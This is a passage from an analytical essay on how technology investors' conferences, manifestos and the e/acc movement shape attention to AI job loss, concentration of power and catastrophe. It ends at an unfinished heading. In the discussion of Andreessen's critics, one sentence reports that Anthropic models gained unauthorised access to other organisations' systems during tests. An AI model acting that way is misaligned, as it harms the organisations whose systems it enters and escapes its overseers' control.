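The "Singularity" is a hypothetical future period in which AI exceeds human intelligence and technology changes life beyond recognition. The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was a non-profit that studied how to stop superhuman AI from harming humanity. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute founded the Singularity Summits in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Thiel, and the events drew audiences of over 800.

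The first summit, at Stanford University, was free to attend. The press release that Yudkowsky (2006) sent to a mailing list, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, names Thiel as a moderator and his hedge fund, Clarium Capital, as one of six co-sponsors. An investor therefore helped pay for one of the early public discussions of whether AI could end human life.

In December 2012 the Institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded. Its corporate partners included Google, Cisco and General Electric. Singularity University (2012) planned to broaden the summit to subjects such as energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported that the Institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". The sale provided more money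 for research on catastrophic risk, but the Institute lost control of a large public event.

Diamandis runs the Abundance Summit as part of Abundance360, a Singularity University membership programme for founders, entrepreneurs and investors. The programme has more than 600 members, who must apply to join. For 2026–27, Abundance360's *Abundance Application* lists annual prices of $12,500 for online access to the summit, $27,500 for attending in person, and $55,000 for extras that include front-row seats and private lunches with Diamandis. According to Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2026*, the theme in March 2026 was "the rise of superintelligence and humanoid robots", and the summit offered the public a livestream of selected talks.

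### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, held a meeting on AI's opportunities and dangers in Puerto Rico in January 2015. About 80 people attended by invitation, including academics, researchers from AI companies and Elon Musk, who later funded research grants. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, co-created Skype, invested in AI companies and funded research on catastrophic risk. The open letter from the meeting came with a list of research priorities that covered both AI's effects on employment and the control of very capable systems.

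In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited more than 100 people to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. The principles called for planning against catastrophic risks, sharing AI's economic gains broadly and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Both meetings were private, but the documents they produced were public. A researcher who had feared looking foolish for discussing catastrophe could now point to a list of respected colleagues who had signed. The signatures made those colleagues' concern common knowledge, which helped the risk get attention, and money from technology investors supported this. The principles only mention the risk, though, so the grants are better evidence that someone took it seriously.

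### The Hill and Valley Forum and "Winning the AI Race"

The Hill and Valley Forum brings technology investors and executives to Washington to meet politicians. According to Dwoskin's *Welcome to the war party* (2026), it began during the Biden administration as a "small anti-China supper club". Its founders are Jacob Helberg, who became an under secretary of state, Christian Garrett of 137 Ventures and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund. They call it an alliance of "technology accelerationists" in a press release that Weekly Voice reposted as *The Hill & Valley Forum Announces New Slate of Speakers* (2026).

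TBPN Digest's *Hill & Valley Forum preview* (2026) reported that about 1,000 people were expected to attend in March 2026 and that panels would be streamed to the public. The organisers also planned joint policy papers on biotechnology supply chains. The New York Stock Exchange describes itself as a partner of the forum in *The Hill & Valley Forum*. Hill & Valley Forum's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* also advertises small meetings of policymakers, founders, investors and security officials, which may matter more than the panels, but gives no programme for them.

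Competition with China is a recurring theme. Renbarger (2025), in *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus*, reports that techno-optimism and hostility to China dominated the 2025 forum. The headline of a report by Munis (2026), in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, named China again the following year. The 2025 forum also included dissenting voices such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has often warned about AI's dangers. Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett list him among that year's headliners in *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast*.

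On July 23, 2025, the forum and the *All-In* podcast, whose hosts are technology investors, held "Winning the AI Race" in Washington. One host, David Sacks, was then the White House's AI adviser. Axios' *Trump to keynote AI event next week* (2025) quoted Helberg's promise to highlight efforts to make the United States the "undisputed world leader" in AI. President Trump spoke and signed executive orders on stage.

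The event was a live podcast with changing guests and an audience of several hundred. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, reports discussion of an arms race with China, supply chains, health care, education and job loss. Sacks called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable", a description other people apply to losing control of AI. David Friedberg, a podcast host and venture capitalist, told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs" and blamed the media for saying otherwise.

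The next day Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the event a victory lap for accelerationists and judged that their outlook had almost entirely displaced the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under President Biden. Sacks and a colleague had spent six months preparing the plan that the event celebrated, so the event can't have caused the plan. But it could show several hundred influential people that the government and the other attendees approved of it.

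### The Progress Conference

The Roots of Progress Institute, a non-profit led by the writer Jason Crawford, has held an annual conference in Berkeley since 2024 for people who want faster scientific and economic progress. The institute's *Progress Conference 2026* advertised about 400 places, by invitation or application, at $700 each. Sponsorships cost between $5,000 and $150,000, and one option was to sponsor a track of talks. The listed benefits for sponsors were publicity, tickets and rooms, and did not include a say over speakers.

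The political analyst Ruy Teixeira found a "fierce and generalized techno-optimism" and quite a few venture capitalists at the 2025 conference. At the 2024 conference, most of the people the blogger Scott Alexander spoke to were worried about AI safety but supported AI anyway, out of a general loyalty to progress. He admitted that these conversations might not have been representative.

The 2026 speakers included Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, the California safety bill that Y Combinator opposed. One of the three tracks covered security and resilience, including AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and another included AI and the labour market. This techno-optimist conference, at least, made room for two of the three risks.

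### What three programmes contain

The table below gives a rough comparison of the events by session title. A session counts towards a topic if its title names the topic or plainly refers to it, and one title can count towards several topics. "Catastrophe" includes efforts to prevent it, such as "Friendly AI". "Competition with China" includes any title about a race between countries. A benefit is a good result for people, such as longer life or cheap energy. The totals include introductions, panels and question sessions.

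| Programme | Sessions | Job loss | Concentration | Catastrophe | Competition with China | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Summits, 2006–2011 | 127 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Abundance Summit, 2026 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hill and Valley Forum, 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The titles come from a volunteer's index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit* recordings, and the forum's press release. The index stops before the 2012 summit, the recordings may leave out some sessions, and the press release lists only the forum's new sessions. The Progress Conference is missing because its page lists tracks and speakers but no sessions, and "Winning the AI Race" is missing because it ran as a podcast.

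Most titles fit none of the five topics. The only one about job loss was "Robotics and structural unemployment", a 2008 talk by the writer Marshall Brain. None was clearly about concentration of power, although a 2007 talk on superintelligence mentioned the "Dilemma of Power". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which was the organiser, gave three of the six talks on catastrophe, so the institute's interests visibly influenced the programme.

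Counting talk titles misses much of what the events covered. In 2006 only two titles referred to catastrophe, but the press release listed questions for nine speakers, and five of those questions concerned human survival or control. Kurzweil's title, for example, was about a "hard or soft takeoff", but the question for him was about how humans would stay in control. The count of benefits is also debatable, since it would rise from 12 to 17 for the Singularity Summits if it included talks on enhancing human minds and bodies.

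The table also doesn't prove that titles about catastrophe became less common after Singularity University took over. Even if they were as common at the Abundance Summit as at the Singularity Summits, a list of 24 titles would have about a 31% chance of containing none.

Sessions at the Abundance Summit included "The Coming Agentic Workforce", a workshop on "Your First AI Employee, Not Your Assistant", and a talk by the head of Agility Robotics on how its robot is "Solving Labor Shortage". All three titles present machines doing people's jobs from the point of view of someone who hires or sells the machines. At a Sequoia event the same year, the partner Konstantine Buhler argued that AI would do to cognitive work what the Industrial Revolution did to manual labour, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*. Investors at these events discussed automation, the cause of possible job loss,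 at length, but the programmes contain much less evidence that they discussed what would happen to the workers.

At the Hill and Valley Forum, four of the seven new sessions were about supply chains or industrial strength. The China column lists only one title, "Winning the AI Race", so it understates the attention that rivalry between countries received.

### The government summits

Governments held their own AI summits in the same years, and the emphasis moved away from safety there too.

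| Summit | Title | Declaration | Investors and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Frontier labs attended, and two start-up investors helped Britain prepare |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Ten countries and the EU put innovation and inclusivity beside safety | 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments |
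| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 signatories backed "inclusive and sustainable" AI, without the US or Britain | A group led by the venture firm General Catalyst announced €150 billion from investors for AI in Europe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the US, called for sharing AI's benefits | Indian conglomerates announced large data-centre investments, and General Catalyst $5 billion for India |

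In a speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance played down the risks of catastrophe and job loss and presented regulation as a cause of market concentration. He told the other delegations, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and turned to AI's opportunities instead. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and that AI would make workers more productive and never replace human beings. When a large established company asked for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

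Vance is a former venture capitalist, and Marc Andreessen had made the argument about established companies in 2023. Investor culture is a plausible source of the American position in Paris, but it explains the change in the summits less well. The Seoul declaration, from May 2024, already referred to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had settled on the title before Trump won the election. France and India also had their own reasons to talk about something besides safety. France wanted investment and had a national AI company, Mistral, to promote, and India wanted poorer countries to have access to AI.

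Investors may have had some influence on France, since Andreessen Horowitz had led a funding round for the French company Mistral in December 2023. But investors also helped organise Bletchley, the summit that gave safety the most attention. Matt Clifford, whose firm Entrepreneur First backs new founders, was the British prime minister's representative for the summit. Ian Hogarth, another investor, led the government's AI taskforce and had publicly called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI".

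Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but its government complained that the statement contained too little about national security and global governance, nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. Governments' economic interests explain the new titles better than investor pressure does, though investors probably had more effect on what the United States said.

The summits also did less about risk than their titles suggest. None of the declarations was binding. Bletchley had a more lasting result because Britain launched an AI Safety Institute there, with its own researchers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit but kept it open.

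### Do programmes follow their audiences?

Organisers who want to sell tickets must offer what people want to hear. If investors already prefer talks on robots to talks on unemployment, a conference full of talks on robots reflects their tastes and may not change anyone's mind.

AI Horizons, an annual summit in Pittsburgh, supports this objection because its speakers became more apprehensive as events and public opinion changed. *Top AI leaders traded full-blown optimism for apprehension* (Crow, 2026) reports that speakers mentioned doom more than once in September 2026, a change of tone from earlier years. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, called for more regulation and cited the growing threat to cybersecurity. Protesters stood outside, and several panellists called the public's concerns natural.

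The Hill and Valley Forum responded less visibly. The day before it met, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Shows Off Dimon and Ties to Trump* (2026) noted growing public concern about AI's economic impact and its use in the Iran war. None of the forum's seven new session titles mentioned either issue. But its audience of investors, executives and officials may not have shared the public's concern.

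An organiser also decides who can attend. Abundance360 selects its members and charges them $27,500 to attend in person, so few people who expect to lose their jobs to robots will be there. The first Singularity Summit was free, and anyone could reserve a seat. Even a programme that gives its audience exactly what it wants can reflect the organiser's choices about whom to admit.

Surveying guests before and after an event would show whether it changed their views. Asking them what they thought the other guests believed would test Chwe's mechanism directly. Without such surveys, the strongest evidence of influence comes from events that produced something new, such as the grants after Puerto Rico or Thiel's investment in DeepMind.

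## Techno-optimist manifestos and the promise of abundance

Investors' essays reach many more people than their conferences do. Nearly 600,000 people read an essay that Sam Altman, by then head of OpenAI, published in June 2025, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Marc Andreessen tried to set the agenda with his manifesto. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview for the newsletter Faster, Please!, he said he had aimed it at elites because they set policy and decide what is in the media.

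### Andreessen's two essays

The first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), came out in June 2023, three months after the open letter calling for a pause. Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). He starts from the claim that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to science, and argues that AI would give everyone more intelligence to draw on. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist would have an assistant. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation".

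He then discusses five fears and rejects four of them. He argues that AI won't decide to kill people because it is code that people own and control, with no more goals of its own than a toaster. He says people who predict otherwise cannot name a test that would prove them wrong. He also argues that attempts to stop AI from producing harmful content would end in censorship, that AI will create jobs and raise wages, and that its owners won't keep the gains because they earn most by selling to as many customers as possible.

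He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help people do bad things, and proposes to address it with existing criminal laws and defensive AI systems. He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins global dominance in AI, so American companies should build as fast as they can. He also suspects that some supporters of regulation want protection from competitors.

Not every investor was persuaded. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder on the blog of the venture firm Point Nine, complained that Andreessen psychoanalysed worried people instead of answering them. The critic Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen calls AI infinitely compassionate when he describes its benefits and mere code when he describes its dangers. The two descriptions are compatible, because a program could behave kindly without feeling anything. But a program could also behave dangerously without being alive,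 as Anthropic models did when they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), makes the more general argument that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Andreessen reasons that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. In his view, growth then pays for everything else a society wants, including welfare.

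Andreessen argues that markets decide which technologies succeed. He writes that no central planner knows as much as buyers and sellers do, and that a seller who fails to please customers must change or leave the market. He cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to one.

This explains well how markets punish a bad product, but it is a poor account of harm to people who neither bought nor sold anything, such as the victims in the example of the fund that refused a safeguard. Markets may not punish that harm, because customers might be delighted with a product that endangers everyone else.

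Andreessen's most quoted claim is that slowing AI down will cause preventable deaths, and that allowing them is "a form of murder". He also lists enemies, which he says are ideas and not people. They include monopolies, central planning and the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that people should hold a technology back until they have good evidence that it is safe. He blames this principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power. He includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" in his list of names for what he describes as a sixty-year campaign against technology.

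The list affects which risks get attention because a reader who accepts it has no reason to ask how large a given existential risk is. Using the phrase already marks the speaker as an opponent. People who disagreed could also lose access to Andreessen. According to the Wikipedia article, he blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel, who had interviewed him earlier that year, published counterarguments. One case is weak evidence that critics were generally discouraged from speaking, but it fits Karpf's description of the manifesto as a password.

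Andreessen insists that he is not a utopian, though he expects technology to drive incomes "into the stratosphere". Meyer (2023) disputed his denial in the headline *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

### Optimists who admit more

Vinod Khosla is as enthusiastic as Andreessen about what AI will do, but he expects many people to lose their jobs to it. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), he estimated that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. He rejects Andreessen's reassurances based on history, arguing that earlier machines helped workers while AI may surpass them. He proposes redistributing income, possibly through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Andreessen thinks such payments would turn people into "zoo animals".

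Altman's recent essays are far more hopeful than his 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence. In *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, he promised that AI would help people with "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*. He also warned that if AI stayed scarce, it could become a tool for the rich and countries could fight wars over it, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. He proposed making computing power cheaper, which requires more of the chips and energy that OpenAI needed anyway.

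Sam Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, predicted "whole classes of jobs going away" but added that "we'll all get better stuff" (TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* quotes both). Altman also wrote that developers must solve the alignment problem and keep superintelligence from becoming too concentrated, so Ars Technica was unfair to summarise the essay's thesis as "all upside". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that Altman was reassuring readers about an outcome that by default would not be fine.

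Peter Diamandis, who runs the Abundance Summit, made many of the same promises before the current boom. In *Abundance* (2012), he and Steven Kotler argued that fast-improving technologies would soon give everyone goods and services once reserved for the rich. They left bioterrorism, cybercrime and unemployment caused by robots to an appendix.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He imagined AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But he wrote that intelligence alone would not be enough, because experiments take time, some data don't exist, and laws and habits change slowly. He was more confident that AI would cure diseases than that it would reduce poverty, and saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. He said little about catastrophe there, having written about it elsewhere.

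| Essay | Job loss | Concentration | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Rejects | Rejects for wealth, but fears cartels protected by regulation | Rejects rogue AI, accepts misuse |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | Rejects | Says markets prevent monopolies | Lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas |
| Khosla, 2024 | Accepts | Accepts growing inequality, thinks monopoly unlikely | Accepts, but fears China more |
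| Altman, 2024 | Accepts some disruption | Accepts if AI stays scarce | Warns of wars over AI |
| Altman, 2025 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Amodei, 2024 | Accepts in the long run | Accepts, especially under authoritarian governments | Accepts, but mostly sets aside |

Andreessen differs from the other three on all three risks. Even people with billions of dollars at stake expect AI to do serious damage to employment, so his manifesto doesn't represent Silicon Valley as a whole.

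### How to admit a risk and still shrink it

A writer can accept that a risk is real and still leave readers less worried than before. Khosla's discussion of uncontrollable AI is a clear example because he states each step of his argument explicitly.

He writes that a malevolent, independent AI is "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and that people must take it seriously. He then compares this threat with the immense benefits of AI, with pandemics and asteroids, and above all with the danger of losing the AI race to China. He proposes more technology as the response, saying that governments and universities should invest heavily in safety research but should not "aggressively regulate AI". By the end of the passage, he counts the threat among "the small risks" that pessimists dwell on.

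Khosla gives some reasons for confidence, such as progress in understanding how models work and the likelihood that many AIs will keep one another in check. But he never estimates the size of the risk, and his argument relies mainly on a comparison with the danger from China. Comparing a risk with a larger one does not reduce it. The comparison counts against safety rules only if they increase the danger from China. Khosla believes they would, because he expects them to slow the United States down while China continues. If a rule caused a delay of only a few weeks, or if China adopted something similar, his argument against it would be much weaker. He dismisses treaties because he thinks nobody could verify them.

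He treats concentration of power the same way. He grants that the heads of technology companies could gain unprecedented power over jobs and wealth, then asks why anyone should prefer Xi Jinping to them. This leaves out the option of avoiding both, which most people worried about either would presumably want.

These steps can also be reasonable. A doctor follows the same sequence when mentioning a side effect, weighing it against the benefit and prescribing a second drug to control it. Khosla does want some action on catastrophic risk. He asks for public money and would require "off switches" after suitable research. Funding, staff and binding rules are all signs that someone takes a risk seriously, but in his essay he supports funding and staff much more than binding rules.

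### Counting the admissions

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure how common this pattern is. The "doctrine" is his term for excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He first listed 19 leaders with power over how companies fund, build and use AI. Fourteen were chief executives or technology chiefs, and five were partners at venture firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.

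He found 32 texts of at least 750 words published since 2017, then picked two by each of the seven leaders who had written most substantially on the subject. Three were investors: Andreessen, Khosla and Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst. The others were Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI.

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences in the 14 texts. One set of labels covered beliefs about technology, such as the belief that it drives progress or will bring a near-utopia. Another covered ten responses to concerns, in three groups:

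- **Acknowledging:** accepting a risk, or reporting someone else's criticism.
- **Addressing:** justifying the risk, refuting it, or proposing a technical or non-technical solution.
- **Marginalising:** deflecting, dismissing, minimising or reframing the concern.

Each label counts for or against the doctrine, with a weight of one or two. The weighted counts per 1,000 words give two totals, PRO and ANTI, from which he calculates two scores:

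Adherence = PRO − ANTI

Balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI ÷ (PRO + ANTI)

His example is a 2,000-word text in which six sentences present technology as the engine of progress, with a weight of two each, and four overemphasize efficiency, with a weight of one each. That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which add (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points to PRO. If responses to concerns add two more points, PRO is 10. If ANTI is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

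The typical text moderately favoured techno-optimism, but views varied widely. Both of Andreessen's essays were strongly in favour and one-sided, Khosla's 2017 essay was close to neutral, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against. Pérez-Urbina calls *Machines of Loving Grace* "benign" techno-optimism because Amodei has great hopes but also proposes non-technical remedies and doubts that progress is inevitable.

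In 13 of the 14 texts, the author followed an admitted risk with a rhetorical move that favoured technology. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which Pérez-Urbina says acknowledges no concerns at all. But the manifesto arguably fits the pattern too, because Andreessen calls it "undoubtedly true" that machines take some choices away from people, then immediately adds that material abundance more than makes up for it.

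The weights call for some caution because admitting a risk adds one point to ANTI, while proposing a technical solution adds two to PRO. Someone who warned that AI might kill everyone and then called for research on how to control it would score as a mild believer in techno-supremacy. If they called for a law instead, they would score three points against it. Refuting a concern also counts towards the doctrine, even if the refutation is correct. The 13 texts therefore show that the sequence is common among these leaders, but not how often they used it to avoid the problem.

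Five of the seven authors scored higher on adherence in their later text, and four of those five became less balanced. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that, with only two texts per author, a different audience or occasion could explain many of the changes. He is the sole author of the study, so it seems that one person labelled every sentence. The study left out speeches, podcasts and short posts, which excluded Elon Musk. It describes what investors and executives write, but did not measure how their texts affected readers.

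### Deaths that nobody counts

The best argument in these essays is that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. People harmed by a product that a regulator approved can be identified and can sue, but no one blames the regulator when people die because it delayed a product that would have saved them.

To show what is at stake, Khosla cites a study in the medical journal *The Lancet*, then about twenty years old, which found that better primary care could prevent six million child deaths a year, or 63% of the total in the countries where most child deaths occurred. He argues that AI doctors could provide that care almost free. A slide in Khosla Ventures' *AI Dystopia or Utopia* (2025) is blunter, calling "doomtalk" a luxury of Ivy League academics "when people need doctors".

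If AI doctors could prevent a tenth of those six million deaths, a rule that delayed their introduction by a year would lead to the deaths of 600,000 children, and their parents would never know that the rule was to blame. Anyone who supports delay should be willing to consider figures like this.

The figure is uncertain, however. Child deaths worldwide have roughly halved since the study without the help of AI doctors, and many of the remaining deaths happen because children lack vaccines, clean water or a nearby clinic. Better advice would solve only part of the problem. A rule requiring more tests of the most powerful new models also need not delay a medical tool built on an older one.

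The strongest reply is that delay does kill people but might also prevent a catastrophe. The harm from a year's delay is large but limited, because the benefits still arrive a year later, while the harm from an irreversible catastrophe has no such limit. If a disaster would kill a billion people, a year's delay that caused 600,000 deaths would still save lives on average, provided it reduced the chance of the disaster by more than 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can tell from the average benefit of past technologies whether a delay would reduce the risk by that much, because a rare disaster may be absent from the record until it happens.

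Optimists have two good answers. First, multiplying a billion deaths by almost any probability can justify stopping almost anything, so Andreessen's demand for a testable prediction deserves a response. Second, delay may not reduce the risk. A pause that nobody uses for safety work only postpones the danger, and a pause that lets a more reckless developer take the lead could increase it. The dispute therefore depends on whether a particular safeguard would work, which neither the manifesto nor a general call for caution can settle.

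### Two meanings of abundance

Average gains also don't show who receives them. Khosla himself acknowledges that AI could raise average incomes while the median falls. Andreessen answers that abundance means falling prices. He argues that every price cut is like a pay rise, and that if energy and intelligence became cheap enough, all physical goods would be as cheap as pencils.

Whether lower prices would compensate someone who lost income depends on which prices fall. A worker who earns $50,000 a year and pays $20,000 in rent has $30,000 to spend on everything else. If AI cut the worker's pay to $30,000 and halved every price except rent, the worker would have $10,000 left after rent, enough to buy what $20,000 used to buy. The worker would still be a third worse off in everything but housing. If rent halved too, the worker would have $20,000 left, enough to buy what $40,000 used to buy,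 and would be better off than before.

In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson use the same word to make a different argument, centred on housing. They say the United States has too few homes, too little clean energy and too little public transport largely because zoning, lengthy reviews and other procedures make it hard to build. They want governments to remove many of those obstacles and become better at building things themselves.

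Andreessen agrees with part of Klein and Thompson's argument. In his June 2023 essay he blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention does most to keep new technology out. The summary of an interview in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) likewise describes regulation, policy and infrastructure as bigger obstacles to progress than technology. But Klein and Thompson want a more capable state, and their plan would work even if AI never improved again. Voters can also check within a few years whether a city has built more homes. By contrast, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about superhuman AI are nearly impossible to verify now because they refer to an undefined future.

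Because the two ideas share a name, support for one can easily be used to promote the other. A politician who promises "abundance" may mean flats near a railway station or a data centre that is supposed to make work unnecessary one day, and someone could support either while opposing the other.

### The tone in 2026

Andreessen's tone has changed little. On New Year's Day 2026, his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode about the manifesto.

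TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* describes a clear softening in OpenAI's tone since 2025, when Altman announced that "the takeoff has started". In a note, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automating everything "is not the future we want", according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* promises "widely-distributed abundance" but also treats the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic".

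Khosla has become more specific about jobs. He said in one interview that he saw no reason why a child who is now five should ever need to look for work (Fortune, 2026). He also said that most of the $15 trillion Americans earn from their labour would go away, according to another Fortune article (2026). The previous month, Citrini Research had published an imaginary account of 2028 in which unemployment reaches 10.2% and share prices fall by 38%. People viewed it more than 85 million times, and the Dow Jones index fell by over 800 points the following Monday. Investors may have sold for other reasons, but by then a gloomy essay about AI could reach as many people as a hopeful one.

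In July, Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Fortune, 2026). He had already called for redistribution in 2024, so his emphasis has changed more than his opinion. He explains his concern in an undated *Financial Times* article, *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, which warns that voters who cannot find enough work may decide that "capitalism itself is the problem". Job loss would then threaten investors as well as workers, so even investors who care only about returns have a reason to take it seriously.

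## Effective accelerationism and its critics

Marc Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints of techno-optimism". The first is @BasedBeffJezos, the Twitter name of a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc). The movement offered investors a theory that speeding up AI is a duty. Its supporters also mocked people who feared a catastrophe as "doomers" and "decels".

### From a Twitter account to a movement

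"Beff Jezos" announced effective accelerationism in May 2022 and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism. In a March 2023 audio discussion with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders had met in similar discussions and "started ripping on EAs and AI safety". Opposition to work on catastrophic risk was therefore part of the movement from the start.

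The theory followed in July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They credit the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In the 1990s Land co-founded a group at Warwick University that mixed philosophy with science fiction and the occult. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes accelerationism as the belief that faster technological progress could transform or even break existing society. It cites a reading of Land in which humanity matters less than the inhuman intelligence that capitalism is producing. Jezos and bayeslord kept the idea that capitalism is an intelligence but were much more optimistic about where it leads. The blogger Xenogothic, who still identifies as an accelerationist, dismissed e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism*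 (2023) as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism".

On December 1, 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Baker-White (2023) wrote in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* that several dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with the movement. They included Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, who called Jezos "brother".

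Verdon founded Extropic in 2022 to design a chip for running AI models. According to Best of AI's summary of the Forbes article, he used the Jezos account to attract staff, investors and partners. Extropic had raised $14.1 million from venture firms in a round led by Kindred Ventures. That is about a thousandth of what Andreessen Horowitz raised in the first half of 2026, so any influence the movement had came more from its ideas and jokes than from its money.

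Investors were receptive to the ideas of effective accelerationism (e/acc) before 2022. Andreessen published the essay *It's Time to Build* in 2020, and the Californian Ideology is decades older. E/acc probably gave many investors a name for what they already believed.

### The argument from physics

Jezos and bayeslord start with living things. A bacterium takes in sugar, uses its energy to grow and divide, and gives off heat. In physicists' terms, it captures free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly a measure of how spread out energy is. The physicist Jeremy England studied how matter with an outside source of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of it, a process he called dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts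 it into more entropy.

Effective accelerationists argue that intelligence helps organisms find energy, and that companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism, in their view, moves resources to the ones most useful to civilisation. They conclude that people have a duty to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process. Because they think nobody can steer such a complicated system from the top, they want free markets to determine how each new technology is used.

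The theorem behind the first step comes from work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks in the late 1990s. It compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, measured in suitable units, then

P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^ΔS, where e is about 2.718.

A process that produces 5 units of entropy is therefore about 148 times as likely as its reverse, and one that produces 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely. But the theorem does not make the second process more likely than the first. Suppose the first has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each second, while the second is hard to start and has a 1 in a million chance. Both can be consistent with the theorem because their reverses are even rarer, yet the process that produces half as much entropy happens 10,000 times as often. Firewood, for example, would release its energy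 much faster by burning than by rotting, but it rots unless something ignites it.

England's equations also account for how hard a state is to reach. They support the modest claim that, under some conditions, matter tends to settle into arrangements that absorbed a lot of energy as they formed. They don't show that the universe favours intelligence, since even a lifeless planet covered in black rock would turn nearly all its sunlight into waste heat.

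The argument still appears in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), which calls the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and gives this as a reason not to halt the growth of computing.

### From "is" to "ought"

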